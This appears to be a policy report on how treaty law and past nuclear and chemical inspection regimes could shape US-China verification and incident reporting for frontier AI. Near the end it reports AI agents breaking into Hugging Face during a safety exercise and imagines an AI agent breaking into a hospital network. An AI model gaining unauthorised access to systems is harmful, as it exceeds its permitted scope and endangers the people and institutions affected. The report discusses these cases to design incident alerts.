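
The judgment also contains the best argument for savings clauses. The judges observed that Thailand could have used the map in 1947 while entering "some kind of reservation" about its correctness. Such a reservation would have been one government's statement about a map that was not originally binding. A savings clause in a non-binding AI arrangement could probably work the same way. It might not create a legal duty, but it would be evidence of what each government meant, and would make it hard for either to claim it had taken the other's silence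 as consent.

### A memorandum that left the dispute open

In 2009 Somalia and Kenya disagreed about their maritime boundary, and both faced a deadline for submitting information on their claims to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore. A commission of experts examines such claims, but it does not consider a disputed area unless every state in the dispute consents. The two governments therefore signed a memorandum in which each agreed not to object to the other's submission. Under the memorandum, the submissions and the commission's recommendations "shall not prejudice the positions" of the two states on the boundary. An AI agreement might work the same way, with a technical body examining material while governments continued to dispute who had authority over it.

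Somalia took the boundary dispute to the International Court of Justice in 2014. Kenya replied that the Court had no jurisdiction because the memorandum required the two states to negotiate a settlement once the commission had finished. The judges rejected this argument in *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), partly because the memorandum's repeated "without prejudice" wording treated the commission's work and the boundary as separate matters. They also noted that Kenya had negotiated over the boundary in 2014 without waiting for the commission, which was consistent with their reading.

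Kenya also argued that Somalia had acquiesced in a boundary along a parallel of latitude. Somalia had not protested when Kenya proclaimed that line in 1979 and 2005, or when Kenya used it in its 2009 submission to the commission. The Court required compelling evidence that Kenya had maintained the claim consistently and that Somalia had clearly accepted it. Kenya's record was inconsistent. Its 1989 statute left part of the boundary to a future agreement with Somalia, and in 2007 and 2008 it asked Somalia to confirm the line, which suggested that the two had not yet agreed on it. The judges quoted the memorandum's savings wording when they considered the 2009 submission, and noted Kenya's admission in the submission that the two states' claims overlapped. The Court also said it could not ignore the context of Somalia's civil war, as MercoPress (2021) reported. The judges found unanimously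 that no agreed boundary followed the parallel, according to the press release on the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2021).

The savings wording helped Somalia, but Kenya's argument might have failed anyway because Kenya had been inconsistent. The United States and China would also have less excuse for silence than a government in a civil war. The Court demands strong proof of a tacit agreement partly because a permanent maritime boundary is "a matter of grave importance". By 2021 it had found a tacit agreement on such a boundary in only one case. Judges might require less proof that a state had accepted something smaller and easier to reverse, such as a yearly visit by foreign evaluators.

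### Why the title does not settle whether a text binds

Somalia's parliament rejected the 2009 memorandum less than four months after ministers signed it, and the government later called it void. The Court held that the memorandum was a binding treaty because it recorded commitments on matters that international law governs and was to "enter into force upon its signature". Somalia's prime minister had authorized the minister in writing to sign it, without mentioning ratification. Somalia said its own law required parliament's approval, but Kenya had no reason to know that. An American official with similar authority could therefore bind the United States by signing a "memorandum" on test summaries, even if Congress objected afterwards.

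The text at issue in the International Court of Justice case *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain (Qatar v. Bahrain)* (1994) looked even less like a treaty. At a summit in Doha in 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their consultations about a long territorial dispute. The minutes began "The following was agreed". They gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court, as Qatar did. Bahrain's minister said he had meant to sign only a "statement recording a political understanding", and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him do more.

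The Court held by fifteen votes to one that the minutes were an international agreement, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. It saw no need to ask what the ministers had intended. The judges contrasted the minutes with those of an earlier committee, which only summarised discussions. Rosenne (2003) describes this emphasis on substance over form as normal international practice.

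A text's title does not make it binding either. In 2004 Gabon registered a "Convention" with the United Nations that Gabon said its president and Equatorial Guinea's had signed at Bata in 1974. The preamble referred to "definitively establishing" the two countries' boundaries. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that the convention was not a treaty with the force of law between them. The judges noted that parts of the text made its main commitments depend on further agreements, which the two states never concluded. Neither state invoked the convention when they negotiated about the same boundaries between 1979 and 2003, and Gabon did not mention it when it protested in 1999 against a decree that used the disputed islands.

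Negotiators who want a non-binding AI text should therefore concentrate on the choices below. The examples of wording are illustrative.

| Drafting choice | Points towards a binding text | Points towards a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | "This agreement is binding under international law" | "This arrangement creates no rights or obligations under international law" |
| Verbs | "Shall", "undertake", "agree" | "Will", "intend", "discussed" |
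| Start | "Enters into force on signature" | "Participants will begin on 1 March" |
| Signatories | Ministers, or officials with written authority to bind the state | Heads of technical institutes, acting only for their institutes |
| Disputes | A court or arbitrator decides | Participants consult each other |
| Later conduct | Governments invoke the text as law and register it | Governments call it voluntary and do not register it |

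The sentence on legal status is the most useful, and neither the Doha minutes nor the 2009 memorandum had one. The other choices still have to be consistent with it. Registration matters less than it may seem to. The Bata text failed even though it was registered, and the Court held that Qatar's six-month delay in applying to register the Doha minutes did not affect their validity.

### What negotiators say before they agree

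International law gives some protection to offers made in talks that fail. In the 1920s Germany sought compensation from Poland for taking over a nitrate factory at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), held in 1927 that it could not take account of declarations, admissions or proposals from direct negotiations that had not led to an agreement. In the dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, Bahrain had proposed a clause to the same effect and Qatar had objected to it. The ICJ noted that the rule exists in customary law even without such a clause.

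Suppose China offered to admit American evaluators to a laboratory in return for looser chip controls, and the talks failed. Under this rule, the United States could not use the offer in court as an admission that evaluators had a right to enter. But the rule does not protect what the parties finally agree, so it did not help Bahrain with the Doha minutes. It also limits only what judges may consider, so officials could still leak the offer or quote it in the next round of talks. The Argentine-British formula is broader because it also covers talks that succeed.

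### Reservations and interpretative declarations

A government may attach its own statement to an agreement instead of negotiating a shared clause. The statement's legal effect depends mainly on its purpose. *Third report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 1998), written for the UN's International Law Commission, uses the Vienna Convention's definition of a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that aims to exclude or modify the legal effect of a treaty's provisions for the state making it. An interpretative declaration only explains what the state thinks a provision means.

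A treaty might require reports on "commercial data centres". If China declared that it understood the phrase to exclude a university's machines, it would be making an interpretative declaration, because the phrase is open to that reading. A declaration that it would not report centres owned by state companies, although the text plainly included them, would be a reservation, even if China titled it an "Understanding".

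Reservations make sense only in treaties with several parties. Pellet treats a "reservation" to a bilateral treaty as a proposal to amend it, which takes effect only if the other party accepts it. The United States and China would do better to put their savings clause in the treaty's text. Both governments would then have accepted it, and it would not be a reservation or a declaration. Statements of non-recognition, such as Kuwait's about Israel, do not fit easily into either category. The International Law Commission's final guide of 2011 leaves them outside its rules on reservations.

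### What a clause cannot do

A savings clause binds only the parties, and in a non-binding text it is only evidence of their positions. Under the general rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. If American companies answered Chinese questions, India could not claim a right under the arrangement to the same answers, but it could cite the practice when asking for them.

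Domestic courts apply their own law, and a clause in an international agreement does not automatically limit what litigants may submit as evidence. A Chinese court hearing a claim against an American developer might accept that the developer's reports do not prove Chinese jurisdiction but still use them as evidence of what the model did. An American judge might decide that a federal agency had no power to collect the reports. The governments could give their clause more force at home by legislating.

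A clause also cannot undo practical changes. A foreign specialist who has learned how a developer tests whether its models help with pathogens will still know it, and a government that knows where a rival's chips are can aim its intelligence work or its weapons more accurately. Legal protection may also have little practical effect. Days before the 2021 judgment, Kenya said it would not recognise the outcome, MercoPress reported.

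### What changes for private developers

Acquiescence and estoppel, as the Court applies them, protect or weaken states' claims. A developer is not normally a party to an agreement between governments and usually can't enforce the agreement's savings clause. The developer's own risks come from domestic law, which differs in detail between countries. The American rules below are general and weren't made specifically for AI.

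One risk is waiver, which means giving up a right, usually knowingly. Letting an evaluator in once does not normally waive the right to refuse the next visit, especially if the contract says it doesn't. Legal protection for confidential material is easier to lose. If a developer gives a federal agency its lawyers' analysis of a dangerous test result, most American appeals courts that have considered the question would treat the privilege as lost towards everyone else too. Trade secret protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, so the developer needs a confidentiality agreement before an evaluator sees anything valuable.

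Cooperation can also become a regulatory precedent. Officials can cite one company's voluntary test when they argue for a law, and someone suing a developer can cite common industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The test does not itself create a duty for the industry, because an American agency generally needs authority from a statute to impose one. A developer can at least record why it agreed to a test, what the test cost and which conditions made it possible, so that officials do not treat a special case as the normal one.

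The most serious risk is probably that an enforcement agency will use what the developer disclosed. The Chorzów Factory rule would not help, because it concerns negotiations between states. Its nearest American equivalent, Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, restricts the use of settlement talks to prove a disputed claim, but it has an exception for some criminal cases in which the talks were with a regulator. It also does not cover ordinary evaluations, which are not settlement talks. A technical institute's promise to use a report only for research might not bind a prosecutor or another agency, and American courts rarely hold the government to an official's informal assurance.

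Stronger protection requires a law or regulation, such as the one in American aviation. Pilots and others can report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration's rules bar it from using those reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect summaries that a developer sends to a technical institute, while leaving the regulator free to investigate the same facts by other means.

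An exchange of test summaries would therefore need several kinds of legal protection. International law governs what the United States and China may infer from each other's conduct. A contract governs what the evaluator may keep, publish or pass on, and whether it must warn the developer of a subpoena in time to contest it. Administrative law governs what an agency may demand and how it may use what it receives. Before promising China that nobody would use a Chinese company's summary against that company in the United States, the US government would have to check whether it could keep that promise under American law.

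## How have inspections worked where status or authority was in dispute?

Inspectors have often worked under agreements whose parties disagreed about authority. They have visited Taiwan regularly for more than fifty years, while a special arrangement for inspecting presidential sites in Iraq lasted a few months. All the cases below involve weapons inspections, not AI.

### Taiwan: inspection without recognition

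In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. On December 9 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, did the same. The IAEA therefore stopped recognising the government in Taiwan, whose reactors it had promised to inspect. According to the *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972), the agency ended technical help and research support in Taiwan, but its inspection agreements stayed in force.

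The United States, Taiwan and the IAEA had signed the main agreement three days before the board's vote. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment since the 1950s on condition that it be used peacefully, and had kept a right to check. Under *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (IAEA, 1972, INFCIRC/158), the IAEA does the checking instead. It keeps an inventory of the American-supplied material and equipment, adds any plutonium they produce, and sends both governments a copy every year. A separate 1969 agreement covered a research reactor that Canada supplied.

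INFCIRC/158 has no savings clause and refers throughout to "the Government of the Republic of China". Its most useful provision for a dispute over status is a fallback to American inspections. The United States suspended its own inspection rights, rather than giving them up, for as long as an item stayed on the IAEA's inventory. If the agency could no longer do its job, the item would be removed from the inventory automatically, and the IAEA could give the United States the information it needed to resume inspections. American inspectors might therefore have returned if the IAEA had been forced out of Taiwan.

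The rest depended on officials not asking the board to decide. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported in March that the IAEA's lawyers considered the old agreements valid unless the board ruled otherwise. If no member objected when the agency published INFCIRC/158, the lawyers would take that as permission to continue. A month later, Aninoiu (1972) wrote in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. Romania was not neutral, since it had proposed the December resolution and thought inspections violated it. Even so, in November the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) advised against raising the matter at the board because Beijing had not asked anyone to.

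The IAEA's labels for Taiwan were inconsistent, which was convenient while the island's status was in dispute. One table in its 1972 report lists the agreements under "China, Republic of", with a footnote disclaiming any opinion on legal status. The next table lists the island's three reactors under "China", in a column for the state in which each reactor is located. The IAEA later settled on "Taiwan, China". Its inspectors work with Taiwan's nuclear regulator, but the agency treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

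This footing made the arrangement hard to update. The board would not approve any new agreement with Taipei, so Taiwan could not conclude the broader agreement that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required of it. In 1998 Taiwan's regulator, now called the Nuclear Safety Commission, instead accepted the IAEA's newer and wider inspection measures through an exchange of letters. The United States, which switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, uses similar language. According to a US government text published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, "the authorities on Taiwan" cannot formally join such treaties but have voluntarily promised to keep their terms, and Washington regards them as bound by the NPT.

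The inspectors found "nothing worrying" in October 1972, according to the Romanian embassy, but they expected the Canadian reactor to let Taiwan produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year soon. In the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC* (1972), American diplomats in Vienna reported that Taipei was trying to buy a French pilot plant for separating plutonium. They doubted that the existing agreements would cover the plant's output or survive a challenge at the board. It was also unclear whether the American fallback would have covered the Canadian reactor.

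Taiwan did pursue work related to nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, as the diplomats had feared. Inspections made this work harder to hide, but stopping it took American pressure. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with details of the work, and the US government made Taiwan shut down the research reactor. Inspections have continued without interruption, and the IAEA now regularly concludes that all nuclear material in Taiwan remains in peaceful use.

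The same method might work for Taiwanese chip figures. A technical body could receive them from a Taiwanese regulator under an exchange of letters, without any government signing a treaty with Taipei. But Taiwan's arrangement began with agreements that already existed when its status changed, and AI negotiators have no such agreements to continue.

### Iran: a right that each side described differently

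Iran and the United States disagree about whether the NPT gives Iran a right to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran says this right includes enrichment, and the United States points out that the treaty does not mention it. The IAEA's basic right to inspect was much less controversial, because Iran had accepted it in a safeguards agreement that took effect in 1974 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974).

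In November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action. It described a future settlement in which Iran would enjoy its right to nuclear energy under the NPT and have a "mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told Iranians that the powers had accepted Iran's right to enrich, but the US secretary of state, John Kerry, denied this. Both readings were possible because the text provided for enrichment in practice without calling it a right.

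The access provisions were much clearer. IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day, and could also visit the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran agreed to this access as "voluntary measures", so it could open the workshops without accepting a permanent duty to do so.

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action went further. Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept more inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to provisionally apply the Additional Protocol, an IAEA text that lets inspectors ask to visit places a country has not declared. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003, but its parliament had never ratified it. Provisional application let inspectors use the wider powers at once, while parliament could wait up to eight years before considering ratification.

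Iran could still object to a visit, but only for a limited time. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared site, Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. If they did not agree within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. The clause stating that the deal set no precedent protected both sides' positions on enrichment. The United States could tell other countries that Iran's enrichment programme gave them no right to their own, and countries that already enriched uranium did not have to accept Iran's limits.

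IAEA reports showed that Iran kept within the deal's main limits until 2019, the year after President Trump withdrew from it and began to restore sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped the wider inspections. World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says* quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, on how stopping them affected the agency's knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. UN News (2025) reported that by June 2025 Grossi could no longer give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

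On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors later regained some access, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the board that November that they had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on February 28, 2026.

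In June 2026 the presidents of both countries signed a memorandum to end that war, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The memorandum started 60 days of nuclear talks, during which Iran could sell oil. Within days, officials disagreed about whether inspectors could return. Grossi said that carrying out the agreement required IAEA access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there were no plans to grant any, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In 2013, by contrast, inspectors knew which plants they could enter even though the two sides disagreed about a right.

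Three months later the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In the quarter before November, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It also wants to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

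Iran says it has not abandoned its obligations under the NPT, but that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further strikes. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the lost inspections blames the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use, which is not the same as finding that Iran diverted any, as reported in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi has proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, which is a form of staged access.

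### Iraq: diplomats at the palace door

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected the biological, chemical and missile disarmament, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear disarmament. Iraq had formally accepted the Council's terms, but by late 1997 it was refusing to open eight presidential sites, which it called symbols of its sovereignty, and the United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq.

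On February 23, 1998, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, signed a memorandum in Baghdad. Iraq promised UNSCOM and the IAEA "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access. Annan would appoint senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors at the eight sites, and a commissioner to head the whole group. The UN restated that its members respected Iraq's sovereignty, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity".

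Iraq could therefore say that it was receiving a diplomatic mission, while the Security Council could say that inspectors had gone wherever they wished. This was enough to get the inspectors into all eight sites in late March and early April, but they found most of the buildings stripped of documents and computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings because they expected air strikes. The inspectors could describe the buildings but conclude very little about what had been there a few months earlier.

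The memorandum did not settle when the inspections would be complete. Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, and the Council would not lift them until UNSCOM reported that Iraq had disarmed. In August, Aziz demanded that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, certify this at once. Butler said he did not have the evidence to do so, and Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections two days later. It ended almost all remaining cooperation with UNSCOM in October, then backed down in November under threat of attack. In December, Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The UN withdrew the inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

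The wording about dignity could not help resolve a dispute over sanctions, though it did not cause these problems. Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and press reports in early 1999 showed that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Having diplomats present at inspections did nothing to reassure Iraq about where the inspectors' information went.

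Inspectors did not return until November 2002. By then the Security Council had withdrawn the special procedure and required the same access to presidential sites as to any others. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991. Four years without inspections had made it easier for other governments to assume that Iraq still had such weapons.

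### Chemical weapons: how managed access works

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, accept that an international body may inspect them. Its negotiators found it harder to decide how far inspectors could go inside a site that also held unrelated military or commercial secrets. They chose managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive items if it answers the inspectors' question in another way. Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating.

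1. The requesting government names the site and explains its suspicion. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that carries out inspections, has 12 hours to stop a frivolous request, but three-quarters of its members must vote to do so.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport. It may propose a different boundary for the site, but it must take the inspectors to a boundary within 36 hours of their arrival. They can watch the exits while the talks continue.
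3. The host briefs the inspectors, and the two sides negotiate which places they will enter. Access must begin within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
4. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.
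5. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. It might partly uncover a machine, for example, or let one inspector look into a room from the doorway.
6. The inspectors report the facts they found and how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention.

The fifth step is the most important. A host may cite its constitution's limits on searches, but not to hide a violation, and refusing entry does not end its duty to answer the inspectors' question. Inspectors can report that the host refused entry and whether the alternative it offered answered the question, without having to decide whether the host's secret is legitimate.

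Suppose an AI evaluator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of virus data. The developer might refuse to open its whole training archive but let the evaluator pick a hundred files at random. If the developer refused this too, it would have to suggest another way to check. The evaluator's report would list each refusal so that governments could judge how far to trust the result.

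No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so inspectors have only rehearsed these steps in exercises, and nobody knows how well they would work between two hostile governments. Iran provides some better evidence, because the 2013 deal gave the IAEA managed access to the country's centrifuge workshops. But Iran had negotiated those visits in advance and expected sanctions relief in return, so agreeing to them was easier than opening a site to a government that had just accused it of cheating.

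### Did ambiguity only postpone the conflict?

The successful arrangements left status or rights vague but set out the inspections precisely. In Taiwan, governments disagreed about what to call the authorities in Taipei, but the inventory listed each reactor. Iran's right to enrich remained unsettled in 2013, yet inspectors could visit Natanz daily. The two texts that quickly led to trouble were less clear about the inspectors' work. In Iraq, inspectors were promised "unrestricted" access but also had to respect dignity, and nobody had settled what would count as finishing their work. The 2026 memorandum with Iran left its signatories disagreeing about whether inspectors could visit at all.

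It also helped when the parties could fall back on something short of force. In Taiwan, they could fall back on suspended American rights, and under the 2015 Iran deal, on a commission that could decide within days. In Iraq, the main response to a refusal was the threat of bombing. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* favours deadlines for access in Iran over "anywhere, anytime" inspections, partly because no country is likely to agree to such inspections. It also argues that inspectors can detect banned nuclear work without them.

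Sceptics could nevertheless cite Iran as evidence that ambiguity merely delays a conflict. The two sides avoided the question of enrichment in 2013, and it was still open in 2026, after two wars. In June 2026 Trump suggested accepting a 15-year suspension of enrichment, while Iran wanted a shorter one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Leaving the question open may also have made the 2015 deal easier to attack in Washington, because its opponents could say that Iran had conceded nothing permanent.

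But the delay was valuable, because from early 2014 until February 2021 inspectors saw more of Iran's programme than its basic safeguards agreement required. Other governments could check claims about secret progress against the inspectors' reports. Even the best estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, depends on information the IAEA had gathered by June 2025. The deal began to collapse when the United States withdrew, and it could have done so even if Iran had formally given up its claim. If Iran had been required to settle the question in 2013, there would probably have been no deal.

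The benefit was small in Iraq, where the palace visits yielded little information and the arrangement broke down within months. Taiwan had the best result, but unlike in the other two cases, the United States had great influence over its government and wanted the inspections to work. An agreement between the United States and China would have no outside power in that role. Ambiguity would then be worth accepting if it produced useful information early, before either side had time to change its mind.

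Israel and the United States bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting, and Iran now cites the danger of further attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. Inspection alone did not make those sites vulnerable, since intelligence agencies also knew about them. Still, Iran's experience makes it harder to dismiss the fear that declared data centres could become targets.

### What nuclear inspectors can do that AI inspectors cannot

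The IAEA's work depends on material that inspectors can weigh, sample and seal. An operator declares how much uranium it has, inspectors measure some of it, and cameras and seals help them notice if anyone moves the rest. By the IAEA's measure, Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. A shortfall of 40 kilograms would therefore be roughly one weapon's worth, though the figure alone wouldn't show where the uranium had gone.

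Inspectors can also partly fill a gap in their knowledge. Grossi said in June 2026 that a first visit to Iran would check whether the IAEA's old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. If inspectors found and weighed all 440.9 kilograms of uranium, they would know that Iran had not used any of it in a secret weapon.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Someone can copy them without changing the original file, so an inspector who returned after a week and found the file in place would not know whether a second copy existed. A seal on the computer would not help if someone had already copied the weights over a network. Verifiers might confirm that a company tested a particular version of a model on a particular day, but they could not account for every copy the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

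AI chips are a better match for uranium because they are countable physical objects. But a count does not show what someone computed on them, and developers can change a model's behavior by training it further after an evaluator leaves. An AI inspection may therefore go out of date much sooner than a uranium measurement.

Giving inspectors access is also riskier for AI models than for nuclear material, because model weights can be copied. A nuclear inspector could hardly carry 40 kilograms of uranium out of Natanz, but an evaluator with direct access to a model's weights might copy all of them without anything going missing.

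## What have governments agreed on frontier AI, and what did they leave open?

In the autumn of 2026 governments made several commitments on frontier AI, but none lets one state inspect another's developers. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, in which developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". About twenty governments went further and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could help with verification.

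### How Washington and Beijing arrived at an incident channel

When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, most of the results they announced were about trade. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* reports new boards for trade and investment and large Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods, but no commitment on AI.

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Chinese state media gave less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in its headline, but its summary described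 consultations on "economic and trade issues".

Infostart, citing Reuters, reports that the United States and China did not discuss American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls are the clearest case of one country's rules affecting what happens in the other, and China could have refused to talk about incidents until the United States loosened them. Leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on the channel. Britain and Argentina similarly reported military movements to each other without discussing who owned the Falklands.

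Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. By the time he left, the two governments had agreed on both the dialogue and the channel.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The United States and China each announced the agreement in their own list of results. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The lists match in substance, and both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

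The United States and China disagree about what to call the technology. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" from now on, but this agreement is not among the eight items on the Chinese list.

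Asked about the name, a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the wording the American side had adopted and that all parties could keep discussing the technology and seeking consensus, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. China neither adopted the American term nor accused the White House of inventing an agreement. This resembles the Soviet promise in 1971 to "raise no objection" to West German consular services for West Berliners.

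The name "superintelligence" (SI) could still cause a practical problem, because many researchers use it only for AI far more capable than people. By that definition, a break-in to a hospital's network by an ordinary AI agent would not count as an SI incident. American officials use the new term for AI generally, so they would probably not argue this, but negotiators could remove the doubt by defining an incident by the harm it does.

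The two lists also differ on Iran. In the American version, Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while in the Chinese version it "should honor its commitment" not to develop one, which makes the duty depend on Iran's own promise. Separate lists let each government describe the same result in terms it can defend at home, but they leave the two governments without a shared text to point to if they later disagree about what the channel is for. China's list refers to a future memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, but mentions no such document for AI.

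### What an alert would involve

Suppose an AI agent running on a Chinese company's computers breaks into an American hospital's network. The public statements do not establish who in Beijing would send an alert, who in Washington would receive it, or what either would do next (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents. Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan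 of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice between these thresholds could determine whether an incident counts. In July 2026, several hundred agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. That would count under Triolo's trigger but might not under a threshold of serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would also require companies to report much more to their own governments. In the United States, this would reopen the question of how much the government can compel AI companies to do, which the White House accord with them left undecided.

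An alert is weak evidence because the sender chooses what to report, but the recipient can sometimes check it. American officials could learn of the break-in from the hospital's own records and compare the alert with what they found. If no alert came, they would learn something about how Beijing was using the channel. They would have no such check on an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and research accidents are the most likely to stay hidden.

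Governments may also hesitate to send alerts for legal reasons. An alert about the hospital could look as if China was admitting responsibility for the damage. Neither list deals with Taiwan. If the agent had broken into a Taiwanese chip factory instead, Beijing might regard the matter as internal, while Washington would want to know about it.

### Testing practices and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent announced the planned exchange of testing practices on November 10, in a New York speech about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

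In such an exchange, an American specialist might describe how to measure whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, and a Chinese specialist might describe a better way to score the answers. Neither would learn whether the other country's newest model had passed, but the exchange could make later verification easier because both sides would have some idea what a reported result meant.

The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met. This did not stop the talks, just as Britain's extension of the Falklands' territorial sea in 1989 did not stop its talks with Argentina.

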